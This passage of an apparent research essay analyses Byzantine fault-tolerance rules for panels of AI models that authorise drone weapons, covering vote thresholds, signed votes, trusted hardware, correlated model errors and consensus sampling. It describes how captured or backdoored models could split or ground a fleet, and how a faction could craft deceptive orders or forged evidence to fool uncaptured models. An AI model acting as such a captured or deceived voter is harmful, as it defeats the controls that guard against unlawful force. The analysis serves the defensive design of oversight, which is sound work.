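When there are more traitors than the limit allows, the guarantee fails completely. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with four replicas, two of them faulty, in which the two honest replicas temporarily cannot reach each other. The faulty pair supports one request with the first honest replica, then a different request with the second, under the same sequence number. Each honest replica sees a valid quorum of three and carries out the request it supported.

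Even when the number of faulty replicas is within the limit, PBFT does not check whether a request is sound. An authorized client can fill a shared file with garbage, and every honest replica will store it. The replicas must also be deterministic, so that the same request in the same circumstances always produces the same result. AI models that judge whether an order is lawful do not meet this requirement, because two honest models may disagree.

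### What signatures change

The three generals failed because a lieutenant could misreport the commander's order. Lamport and colleagues show that unforgeable signatures remove this problem. If a traitorous commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and to retreat for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders. Both then have proof that the commander is a traitor, and they follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating. If a lieutenant is the traitor instead, that lieutenant cannot forge the loyal commander's signature on a false order.

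When there are several traitors, a traitorous commander might still cause disagreement by withholding an order until the last round and then showing it to only one loyal lieutenant, who would have no time to pass it on. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog about distributed computing, explains a solution that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. With up to f traitors, the exchange lasts f + 1 rounds, and a participant accepts an order in round k only if it carries k different signatures, including the commander's. An order accepted in the last round therefore has f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest participant who has already sent the order to everyone else.

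The signed-message method withstands any number of traitors, but it only ensures that honest participants accept the same message from one sender. If the members then decide by majority vote, the group still needs 2f + 1 members to withstand f traitors, as a panel with a single gate does. Lamport's note gives 2f + 1 as sufficient with signatures.

The method also requires messages to arrive within a known time and participants to be online to receive them. A drone that has been out of contact cannot check when the others received an order. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the method therefore fails for offline observers once half or more of the participants are traitors.

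### What delays change

An attacker who can jam or slow a network can remove the guarantee that messages arrive within a known time limit. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks where messages arrive within some limit, but the participants either don't know the limit or don't know when it will begin to hold. They proved that such a network needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f traitors, even if nobody can forge a signature.

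The proof compares three situations. Suppose six participants form three pairs, P, Q and R, and the group must withstand two faulty members. Each participant starts with a preference, and if all six prefer the same thing, the group must choose it.

- In the first situation, everyone prefers to retreat, but the R pair has crashed. P and Q must eventually decide to retreat without hearing from R.
- In the second, everyone prefers to attack, but the P pair has crashed. Q and R must eventually decide to attack without hearing from P.
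- In the third, P prefers to retreat, R prefers to attack, and both pairs are honest and working. The Q pair are traitors, who treat P as they would in the first situation and R as they would in the second. The network delays every message between P and R.

In the third situation, P receives the same messages as in the first and decides to retreat, while R receives the same messages as in the second and decides to attack. Signatures do not help, because the traitors sign contradictory messages of their own rather than forging anyone else's. P and R could expose the traitors by comparing the messages they received, but their messages to each other arrive too late. P cannot wait to hear from R, because R may have crashed.

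Dwork and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, if no time limit ever holds, no protocol of the kind they study can guarantee a decision when even one participant might crash. PBFT avoids this result by offering a weaker guarantee. It prevents conflicting decisions however long the delays are, but it guarantees that decisions get made only if the delays do not keep growing faster than its timers.

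### What trusted hardware changes

Another way to reduce the number of participants is to make equivocation physically difficult. Chun and colleagues proposed giving each computer a small trusted log for its messages. The log numbers each entry, never overwrites one, and issues signed proof of its contents. The other participants accept only messages with this proof. A captured participant can still lie or stay silent, but it cannot give two different answers to the same question without being detected.

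Any two quorums then need to share only one member, even a traitor, because that member can support only one of two conflicting decisions. As with crashes, the group needs 2f + 1 members, so seven participants can withstand three traitors instead of two. Chun and colleagues built a version of PBFT on this principle and found that a file service ran about 4 percent slower with it than with ordinary PBFT.

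They also built a version that keeps 3f + 1 replicas and uses the logs for additional safety. It continues to make decisions with up to f faulty replicas. With between f + 1 and 2f faulty replicas, it may stop making decisions, but it will not make conflicting ones. They suggest it for uses such as high-volume banking, where a wrong record is worse than a delay.

The logs reduce the number of participants needed only when combined with signatures that anyone can check. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, proved that on a network with unpredictable delays, neither logs nor signatures alone can bring that number below 3f + 1. If messages are unsigned, a traitor who tells everyone the same thing can still misreport what somebody else said. With signatures but no logs, a traitor can sign two conflicting messages and send them to participants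 who cannot compare them in time.

The table gives the smallest group that can withstand f faulty members. "Any size" applies to passing on one sender's message, not to a majority vote.

| What faulty participants can do | Messages arrive within a known time | Delays are unknown but limited |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any size | 2f + 1 |
| Lie, without trusted logs or signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
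| Lie, but not forge signatures | Any size | 3f + 1 |
| Lie, but neither forge signatures nor equivocate | Any size | 2f + 1 |

The protection from trusted logs also depends on who installs them. Chun and colleagues note that a bank worried only about outside attacks on its software can equip its own computers. If the operators themselves may be malicious, a third party such as a hardware manufacturer has to provide the logs. A panel of models from competing AI developers would need such a third party, since any of the developers might belong to the faction. If the faction controlled the manufacturer, it could tamper with every log, and the panel would again need 3f + 1 members.

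## When is a count of votes enough, and when are more models needed?

A panel can do two jobs. *Authorization* means deciding whether one proposed order has enough support to go ahead, which takes only a correct count of signatures. *Agreement* means keeping many weapons, or many computers, to the same order. This is the Byzantine generals problem, and the rule that members must number more than three times the traitors applies to it. A designer who confuses the two jobs may add models the panel doesn't need, or may set a threshold that lets half a fleet attack a target the other half is guarding.

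The table compares four designs that must withstand f captured models. It assumes that no weapon can fire without valid votes and that no commander has an emergency override.

| Design | Models needed | What decides the number |
|---|---|---|
| One gate counts signed votes | 2f + 1 | Every vote goes to one sound gate, which handles one order at a time |
| Each weapon counts votes on a single order | 2f + 1 | There is no rival order to approve |
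| Each weapon counts votes on rival orders | 3f + 1 | A captured model can sign both orders |
| The models settle on an order by exchanging messages | 3f + 1, or 2f + 1 if signed messages always arrive on time | Whether an attacker can delay messages |

### One gate that counts signed votes

When every vote goes to one sound gate, 2f + 1 models and a threshold of f + 1 are enough. The models don't need to communicate. A captured model gains nothing by signing both a yes and a no, because the gate receives both votes and can discard them.

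Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, gives the same number for ordinary computers. If 2f + 1 computers run copies of a program, most of the outputs are still correct after f of them fail. But all the non-faulty copies must process the same requests in the same sequence, which is itself an agreement problem. A gate that counts votes on a single order to use force has an easier task, since it only has to check that the votes are all about that order.

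He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a prototype of such a gate for cloud computing. An AI agent proposes a change to a company's systems, such as deleting old backups, and other models vote on it. Each signed vote contains a sequence number and separate digital fingerprints of the proposal and the evidence. The gate works out for itself which models should have voted and checks their signatures. It makes the change only if the votes satisfy the approval rule and carry the current sequence number. The riskiest proposals went to seven models, and the median decision time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds depending on the risk.

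The fingerprints would stop a faction from combining approvals of different texts. Suppose a general sends three models an order to guard the parliament and two others an order to clear it. All five may approve what they received, but the gate won't count five approvals for either order.

The sequence number lets the gate handle one order at a time. Once it has carried out order 25, it moves on to 26, and votes for a conflicting order 25 have no effect. Two conflicting orders with the same number therefore can't both take effect, even if both collect enough signatures.

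A captured model can still decide a close vote. If an order needs four approvals out of seven and the six uncaptured models are evenly split between two orders, the captured model determines which one passes. But only one passes, and three uncaptured models supported it.

### Many weapons that each count votes

Suppose each of a hundred drones carries its own gate. The models broadcast their votes by radio, and a drone takes off when it has received enough votes. If the panel is considering a single order, 2f + 1 models are still enough to keep f captured models from forcing or blocking it, because each drone applies the same test that a central gate would.

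The drones may still not act together. Suppose a panel has five models, two of them captured, and a threshold of three. Two of the uncaptured models approve a launch and the third refuses. One captured model then sends its approval to only fifty of the drones. Those fifty count three approvals and take off, while the others count two and stay on the ground. The captured model has decided which drones fly, even though it has not forced a launch that every other model rejected. If the mission was to defend the parliament, fifty drones may be too few.

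The drones can fix this by sharing votes. As *uBFT* (2022) explains, anyone who has checked a digital signature can pass it on to others, who can check it too. Some authentication methods that need less computation don't allow this. A drone with three valid approvals can therefore forward them, and every drone that receives them in time will also take off. This requires working links but no extra models. A captured model could still release its vote seconds before the deadline, so that distant drones would receive it too late.

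Separate counters can also disagree about which of two orders has won. Schneider gives the example of several computers that each count the votes in an election. If nobody can vote twice and a win takes more than half the votes, every computer names the same winner, whatever sequence the votes arrive in. If somebody can vote twice, the computers may name different winners. When a panel votes on two rival orders, a captured model can vote for both.

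### Rival orders and the splitting count

Rival orders are likely in a coup. A president and a vice president may each claim to be the lawful commander, and one may order the drones to guard the parliament while the other orders them to clear it. If the drones count votes separately, both orders might pass.

Suppose c of the panel's n models are captured. Each captured model can sign both orders, but each of the other n − c models signs at most one. The two orders can therefore collect at most 2c + (n − c) = n + c signatures in total. Both orders need 2k signatures in total to pass, so c must be at least 2k − n, the same splitting count that the overlap between quorums gave.

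This is the faction's best case, in which the uncaptured models split evenly. If only s of them approve the less popular order, the faction must supply the other k − s approvals. If none approve it, the faction needs k captured models, the same as the forcing count.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) notes that with 3f + 1 models, only a threshold of 2f + 1 votes keeps f captured models from either splitting the panel or blocking it. The first three rows of the table apply this rule to one, two and three captured models. The last row shows a panel of seven under majority rule.

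| Models (n) | Threshold (k) | Captured models needed to block every order | Captured models needed to pass two conflicting orders if the rest are evenly divided | Captured models needed to pass an order that all the others reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In the first three rows, f + 1 captured models can block every order or exploit a division among the rest, but forcing an order takes 2f + 1 captured models.

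Under majority rule, one captured model out of seven can split the fleet. If the other six are divided three and three between conflicting orders, the captured model can sign both, giving each order four approvals. A single gate would carry out whichever order reached it first, but drones that cannot contact each other might carry out both. Majority rule does make blocking harder, because it takes four captured models instead of the three needed when the threshold is five. But raising the threshold by one adds two to the number of captured models needed to split the fleet and subtracts only one from the number needed to block an order. Requiring a fifth approval therefore adds a lot of protection against splitting.

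The faction might be able to arrange an even division. Suppose each uncaptured model signs the first order that seems lawful and refuses any later order with the same number. The faction can deliver one order first to three of these models and the other order first to the remaining three, which divides them even though they haven't disagreed about anything.

The splitting count assumes that an uncaptured model never signs two conflicting orders. He and Yu prove that the models' mistakes about an order's merits don't affect this count, since a model that wrongly approves one order still can't sign a conflicting one. But a language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the software that holds its signing key must keep a record of what it has signed.

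That software must also be able to recognize conflicting approvals. In He and Yu's scheme, two approvals conflict if they have the same sequence number but different content. Orders with different numbers do not conflict, so a model may properly approve an attack as order 25 and then its cancellation as order 26, but a drone that receives only order 25 would still attack.

### Signers that cannot vote twice

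Trusted hardware like the logs described earlier would let a designer keep separate vote counters with only 2f + 1 models. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways such hardware can deal with equivocation.

One way is to detect conflicting statements. The hardware numbers everything its owner signs, so a recipient can look for contradictions and gaps. If a leader signs conflicting statements as numbers 47 and 55, a recipient who sees both can prove that the leader lied. If the leader hides number 47, the recipient accepts nothing after 46. This method requires each recipient to see the whole series.

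The other way is to prevent equivocation. The hardware gives each decision a fixed label and signs only one statement per label. A recipient can then trust a single vote without seeing any others, which would suit a drone that has been out of contact. The hardware is more complicated because it has to apply the rules for labeling decisions.

Giving trusted hardware to only some of the models may not reduce the number of models needed. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that a system which must both avoid conflicts and keep making decisions despite f faulty participants needs either 3f + 1 participants in total or 2f + 1 with trusted hardware. To withstand two captured models, a panel could have seven models without the hardware or five with it. Six models, three of them with the hardware, would not be enough.

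### When no order wins

A threshold high enough to stop two conflicting orders from both passing can also stop either from passing. Suppose seven uncaptured models must choose between the president's order and the vice president's, and an order needs five approvals. If four support the president and three support the vice president, neither order passes. The drones then stay where they are, which gives a faction that wants them grounded what it wants without capturing any models.

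A gate could avoid this by asking about one order at a time, which turns the choice into two ordinary authorizations. The models would vote on the president's order, and then on the vice president's if the first one failed. But several models might find either order acceptable and approve whichever comes first, so whoever chooses which order they vote on first could decide the result. The alternative is for the models to agree among themselves on which order to authorize before the drones receive anything.

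### Models that exchange messages

When the models have to reach a common decision by exchanging messages, they face the Byzantine generals problem. If an attacker can delay the messages, the panel needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, even if the messages are signed. If signed messages always arrive within a known time, 2f + 1 members are enough.

*Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for networks with reliable timing. A leader signs a proposal and sends it to all participants. They forward it to each other, so if the leader has signed two different proposals, the honest participants find out before they commit to either. A participant that finds no contradiction commits once it has f + 1 matching requests to commit, then notifies the others. When the leader is honest, a decision usually takes three rounds of messages.

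A group of f captured participants needs only one honest participant to reach f + 1. On a panel of five with two captured models, the faction could jam the links to one honest model and leave it with an outdated view of the vote. That model and the two captured ones would then form the three-model group needed for a conflicting decision. The protocol's guarantee therefore depends on every honest message arriving on time. Plotters inside a government may well control part of the communications network, so a panel that relies on messages between models should have 3f + 1 members.

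The models don't have to run this protocol themselves. *Parallel and Asynchronous Smart Contract Execution* (2023) describes a proposal by Yin and colleagues to divide the work between two groups of servers. One group agrees on the order of the requests and needs 3f + 1 members. The other carries them out and needs only 2f + 1, though f can differ between the groups.

A weapons panel could use the same division. Seven ordinary computers would agree on which order is number 25, and five AI models would vote on whether to approve it. Each drone would need signatures from five of the computers and three of the models, which would let the panel withstand two captured machines in each group. The computers could certify only one order as number 25, so the models could not split the fleet between two orders. Ordinary computers are also deterministic, as this task requires, and are probably easier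 to obtain than two additional capable models from independent developers.

### A proposal to apply the rule to AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose replacing a single AI system with 3f + 1 AI modules that receive the same input and vote on what to do. The modules should differ in design and preferably come from different vendors. Either a central voter counts their votes or the modules exchange messages and decide together. The paper sets out an architecture and reports no tests of it.

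deVadoss and Artzt give the same number of modules with or without a central voter, and calculate that withstanding one faulty module takes four times the computation of running a single module. If the central voter is sound, however, three modules and a threshold of two are enough to withstand one captured module, whether it tries to force an action or block one. deVadoss and Artzt mention this two-out-of-three rule as a faster option that may tolerate faults less well.

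Their examples include both jobs. In a self-driving car, the modules authorize an action by voting, and a central controller brakes or continues according to the result. In a drone swarm, the drones agree among themselves on which target to track, and a few faulty drones might lead the others to different targets. The swarm needs the larger number unless it has trusted hardware or reliable timing.

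Another example has five modules, one of which may be faulty. deVadoss and Artzt first require four modules to agree, but then allow an action after "3 (or 4)" have signed off. Three is enough at one gate, because a faction would have to capture three modules either to force an action or to block one, and the example only requires protection against one faulty module.

Three approvals out of five are too few if separate machines count the votes. Two groups of three may share only one module, and if that module is faulty and the other four are split two and two, it can give both sides a third approval. With a threshold of four, any two groups share at least three modules, so one faulty module cannot produce two conflicting decisions. The threshold can't be five, because a faulty module could then block every decision by staying silent.

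deVadoss and Artzt set the quorum at 2f + 1 votes, where f is the number of modules that may be faulty. If one module may be faulty, the quorum is three. That prevents conflicting decisions among four modules, but with five, two groups of three can share only one module, and that module may be the faulty one. The threshold then has to rise to four.

### The gate as a target

A single gate reduces the number of models needed, but only if that device can be trusted completely. A faction that can alter the gate can force an attack without capturing any models, and it can ground the fleet by switching the gate off. deVadoss and Artzt criticize safety systems that rely on one monitor because it is a single point of failure, but the central voter in their own design has the same weakness. In their prototype, He and Yu also assume that the computer running the gate can be trusted, although the models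 may be compromised.

In February 2022, a thief took about $320 million from Wormhole, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains (Fortune, 2022). Wormhole relied on signed approvals from a group of validators, but the security firm Halborn found that it had failed to verify signatures properly. The thief therefore did not need to win over any validators, and a higher threshold would not have helped.

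Still, a gate is much easier to secure than a model. It only has to check signatures and count, so engineers can examine every step, which they cannot do with a large neural network. Bessani and colleagues set three conditions for trusting such a component. It must have sole control of the resources it protects, it must resist tampering, including through its own inputs, and somebody must have verified that it works. For a weapon, the first condition means that every path to the firing circuit, including maintenance ports and spare cables, must go through the gate.

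The condition about inputs favors a simple voting rule. The gate in He and Yu's cloud prototype checks weighted votes, vetoes and limits on how similar the models may be. These checks may improve its decisions, but each one adds code that an attacker could exploit, so a gate that only counts up to five votes has fewer ways to fail.

### Would more gates help?

Schneider argues that a system with only one vote counter cannot tolerate every failure of a single component, because the counter itself may fail. He proposes duplicating both the counter and the device it controls. An aircraft's wing flap, for example, might have several actuators, each with its own vote counter, and move in whichever direction most of them push it.

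A drone could have three gates, each controlling a switch, with a firing circuit that closes only when two of the three approve. The gates' own forcing and blocking counts would both be two. Something must still combine their signals, as the mechanical force of the actuators does in the wing flap. In the drone, the wiring of the firing circuit would do this. Replication therefore leaves a final point of failure, but the wiring is simpler than a computer, and because it is inside the weapon, a faction would have to reach the drone to alter it.

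The three gates must also receive the same votes. Connecting them all to one wire does not guarantee this because, as Lamport and colleagues point out, a faulty source can send a borderline signal that some receivers read as a one and others as a zero. If the gates receive different votes, they may fail to reach two approvals even though the panel supports the order. The gates can reduce this risk by passing the signed votes to each other, as drones can.

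Giving every drone its own set of gates also removes the central device that could release the whole fleet. This matters especially in a coup, because the officials who run a central gate may belong to the faction. But each drone now counts votes separately, so captured models can try to split the fleet by sending different drones conflicting votes. A panel of five with a threshold of three withstands two captured models only if it has a single gate or some other protection against double voting. A panel of seven with a threshold of five withstands two without such protection. Spreading the gates across the fleet therefore requires f more models to withstand f captured ones, unless the designer adds trusted signers or a separate group of computers to put the orders in sequence.

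The extra gates provide less protection if they all run the same software. One flaw, or one malicious update from the manufacturer, could then open every gate in the fleet at once. If each drone instead carried gates from three manufacturers and needed two of the gates to approve, a faction would have to subvert two manufacturers to bypass the panel.

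## What if models that nobody has captured approve an unlawful order?

The Byzantine results guarantee that honest participants agree on an order, but they don't guarantee that the order is lawful. Seven uncaptured models could all receive an order to clear the parliament, accept a general's false claim about terrorists, and sign valid approvals. The attack would be unlawful even though the gate counted the approvals correctly and every drone followed the same order.

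He and Yu call this the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that a participant follows the voting rules. An *honest error* is a wrong vote by an uncaptured model that follows those rules. The model signs one vote on the order it received and sends it on time, but misjudges the order.

### Two limits on honest errors

He and Yu set separate limits for the two ways an uncaptured model can be wrong. The limit e is the largest number of uncaptured models expected to approve the same unlawful order, and u is the largest number expected to fail to approve a proper one, whether they refuse it, abstain or answer too late. Captured models count towards f, not e or u.

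Both limits can be exceeded. A designer chooses an acceptable risk, such as 1 percent, and sets e to the smallest number for which the chance of more than e mistaken approvals is no greater than that risk. Changing the models, their instructions, the evidence they receive or the kinds of orders they judge may change e and u.

Suppose up to f models are captured. The threshold k must then meet three conditions:

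- k > f + e. An unlawful order can collect f approvals from captured models and e from mistaken ones, and these must not be enough.
- 2k − n > f. The splitting count must exceed the number of captured models, so that two conflicting orders cannot both pass.
- k ≤ n − f − u. A proper order may lose f approvals to captured models and u to honest errors, and the remaining models must still reach the threshold.

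The first two conditions set minimums for the threshold k, and the third sets its maximum at n − f − u. Substituting this maximum for k gives n > 2f + e + u in the first condition and n > 3f + 2u in the second. If a panel meets both requirements, it has a workable threshold. With no honest errors, the stricter requirement is n > 3f, the original Byzantine rule.

A single gate that handles one order at a time doesn't need the second condition, so its panel only has to satisfy n > 2f + e + u. The table gives the thresholds that work in each case.

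| Models (n) | Captured (f) | Wrongly approve (e) | Fail to approve (u) | Thresholds that work at one gate | Thresholds that work with separate vote counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | None | None |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | None |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4, 5 or 6 | 6 |

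With four models and a threshold of three approvals, an unlawful order fails even if one model is captured and another approves it by mistake. A second mistaken approval would let the order pass. Raising the threshold to four would prevent that, but the captured model could then block every order. If one uncaptured model might instead fail to approve a proper order, the captured model could also withhold its approval, leaving only two certain approvals when three are required.

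With five models, and f, e and u all equal to one, a threshold of three works at a single gate because an unlawful order gets at most two approvals and a proper one gets at least three. But the splitting count is only one, so separate vote counters could accept conflicting orders. Adding a sixth model and raising the threshold to four prevents this.

With a threshold of five, the panel of seven can stop an unlawful order even if two models are captured and two others approve it by mistake. But the two captured models can block a proper order, such as a lawful defense, if even one of the other five hesitates to approve it.

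### How errors help a faction

A faction needs k approvals to force an unlawful order. If e uncaptured models approve the order by mistake, the faction has to capture only k − e models. For example, suppose launching the drones takes five approvals. If two uncaptured models believe the story about terrorists, the faction needs to capture three more. If five believe it, the faction doesn't need to capture any.

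Errors also make blocking easier. If u uncaptured models are already withholding approval, the number that must be captured to block an order falls from n − k + 1 to n − k + 1 − u. The forcing and blocking counts then add up to n + 1 − e − u instead of n + 1, and changing the threshold can't recover the missing e + u. The splitting count stays the same.

### Why counting votes is not enough

He and Yu prove that no rule based only on who voted and how they voted can guarantee that an approved order is proper. Suppose five models approve an order to clear a building after a report that terrorists have seized it. The five signatures can be identical whether the report is true or the general invented it, so a gate that checks only the votes must release the drones in both cases or in neither.

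The panel therefore needs something besides votes. He and Yu list an exact test that a computer can apply, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, and a justified limit on how many models will wrongly approve together. A map of places where the drones may never fire would be an exact test. It could protect the parliament even if all seven models were fooled, but it would also stop the drones from firing there to defend it.

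Another of their theorems concerns copies of one model. Suppose a flaw makes a model approve any order that cites a certain emergency law, and 2 percent of unlawful orders cite it. If the panel has enough copies of that model to reach the threshold, it will approve at least 2 percent of unlawful orders, however many more copies the designer adds. Extra copies can still protect against power cuts and random slips.

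He and Yu illustrate the effect with invented figures for two panels of seven models, each with one captured model. In the first, all seven are copies of one model, e is five and u is two. The threshold would have to be above six to prevent a wrongful approval and no higher than four to let proper orders through, so none works. The second panel draws on three families of models, with varied instructions and sources, and its e is two and its u is one. Only a threshold of five works. Whether real models from different developers would have such a low e has to be measured.

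### Independent programs that failed together

Shared errors matter because independent errors rarely produce enough votes to approve an unlawful order. Suppose each of seven uncaptured models wrongly approves 5 percent of unlawful orders. If their errors are independent, five or more of the models will approve about six in a million unlawful orders. If they always make the same errors, all seven will approve five in a hundred.

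In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs for the same task and the majority output wins. Engineers once hoped that the programs would fail independently, which would make a wrong majority much less likely. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that examined radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

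In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point in the middle. Four assumed they could compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which was false at the computer's limited precision. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might still help, but that engineers could not calculate its benefit by assuming that the programs failed independently.

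*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Tools and models from several developers wrote programs in three languages, and 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many programs from different coding tools failed on exactly the same inputs. A common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

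Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. A group can outvote one bad program, but it still fails when most of its members make the same mistake.

### Shared errors among language models

Studies that ask language models questions directly have found the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. Better models should make fewer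 mistakes, which lowers e, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to outvote because more of the models share them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses to shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each of 1,000 questions. The *effective number* of votes is the number of independent voters that would give as much information as the panel:

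effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and one if they always coincide. Kohli found an average of 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a panel of unlimited size would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On 29 of those, nearly 3 percent of the total, all nine gave the same wrong answer. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If models judged orders this badly, a designer who accepted a 1 percent risk would have to set e at nine, the whole panel, and no threshold would work.

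Even on the questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent votes. This subset matters because orders to use force may be clearer than the full set of questions, many of which divided the human judges too. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each came from two different developers.

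The figures differ for other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models judging the quality of AI answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family or the style of instructions did not remove the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

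A test on legal questions comes closer to the panel's job. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model chose the correct answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

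On 27 of the questions, at least 12 of the 15 models were wrong. Some of these questions were unfair, because they depended on a document the models didn't have or a ruling that came after their training. A panel judging an emergency order could also lack a crucial document or not know about a recent court decision.

None of these experiments involved authorizing force, so they can't supply a value for e. They do show that a designer can't calculate e by multiplying the models' separate error rates. The average correlation isn't enough either. He and Yu point out that two panels with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often many models fail at once. The designer has to test the whole panel on the same orders and count how many models wrongly approve each one.

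### Orders written to deceive

Even a careful test of the whole panel can underestimate e, because a faction chooses its order and its wording. Suppose only one order in 100,000 would fool five uncaptured models. A test with a thousand typical orders would probably include no such order, but a faction needs to find only one. If the panel's models are sold to the public, the faction can try different wordings in private until enough of the models approve.

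He and Yu accept this objection. A limit measured on routine requests is an average, and it may not hold against someone who studies the panel and then chooses requests. Protecting against such an opponent requires e to hold for the most deceptive order the gate would accept. One forged report given to every model could raise e sharply, even if the models had little else in common.

They recommend testing with forged evidence, ambiguous rules and hidden instructions. Test results should expire, typically after 30 days, and immediately if a developer changes a model. Requests unlike those in the tests should go to people. A weapons panel could also accept orders only in a fixed format and limit how often a commander may resubmit one, which would leave a faction fewer wordings to try.

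These measures make deception harder, but they don't show how badly a panel could fail in the worst case. If a panel rejected all 500 unlawful orders in a test, the designer could be 95 percent confident only that it would approve fewer than about 0.6 percent of similar orders. That limit wouldn't apply to orders that used a trick the testers hadn't thought of.

A more cautious designer could count every model that a faction might deceive as captured. With one captured model and two that might be deceived, the ordinary Byzantine rule then requires ten models. He and Yu consider this too pessimistic, because a deceived model still doesn't sign conflicting orders. If the faction can trick the same two models into either approving an unlawful order or refusing a proper one, f is one and e and u are both two, so eight models with a threshold of five are enough.

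Adding models helps only if most of the new ones resist deception. Suppose a faction can word an unlawful order so that up to 60 percent of the uncaptured models approve it, and can use false evidence to stop up to 40 percent of them from approving a lawful one. An unlawful order can then get 60 percent of the uncaptured votes, and a lawful order is guaranteed only the same share, so no threshold can reliably block the unlawful order and pass the lawful one, however large the panel.

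### Comparing probabilities instead of counting votes

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a different way to combine models, meant to prevent harm that nobody can detect by inspecting an answer, such as a security hole in a program or a secret message in a picture. A captured model that writes a flight plan for the drones might hide something similar in it. The method uses the probability that each of the other models would have written the same plan, rather than their judgments of whether it looks safe.

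A language model can calculate the probability that it would have produced a given text. Suppose there are three models and the designer expects at least two to be safe. The method works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and has it write a plan.
2. Each of the three models calculates the probability that it would have written the same plan.
3. The method divides the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, and accepts the plan with a probability equal to the result.
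4. If it rejects the plan, it starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, written R, it abstains.

Suppose a captured model writes a plan that it would produce nine times in ten, while each of the other two would produce it once in a thousand. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.001, and the average of all three is about 0.3, so the method accepts the plan about one time in 300. If all three models were equally likely to write the plan, the method would always accept it.

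Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe result is at most R times the average risk from the safest models, where the designer chooses how many models to include in that average. If two of three models would each write a harmful plan once in a million times and R is ten, the risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The result holds for any definition of "unsafe," and the method works without identifying which models are safe.

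The method abstains often if the safe models tend to write different plans. The *overlap* between two models is one if they give every answer with the same probability and zero if they have no possible answer in common. In an example with three models, the two safe ones have an overlap of 0.2, and the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, which is about 35 percent for ten attempts and 0.5 percent for 50. But allowing 50 attempts instead of ten also makes the limit on risk five times as high. For long texts, the overlap between ordinary language models may be tiny.

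Consensus sampling protects better against hidden loyalties than against deceptive orders. A faction that plants a secret trigger in one model gains little if the other two would almost never produce the harmful plan. But a deceptive order may raise the risk in all three at once, and Kalai and colleagues note that some tricks work on many models. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) says that today's models might have a 5 percent chance of falling for such an attack, and that a guarantee of at most ten times that risk is not very useful.

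The guarantee also applies to one request at a time, so the risk can build up if a faction keeps making requests. It also depends on truthful probabilities, which a captured model might falsify unless somebody else runs the model and calculates them. If the method abstains when the speaker of the parliament calls for help, the drones stay on the ground, as they would if the models had refused.

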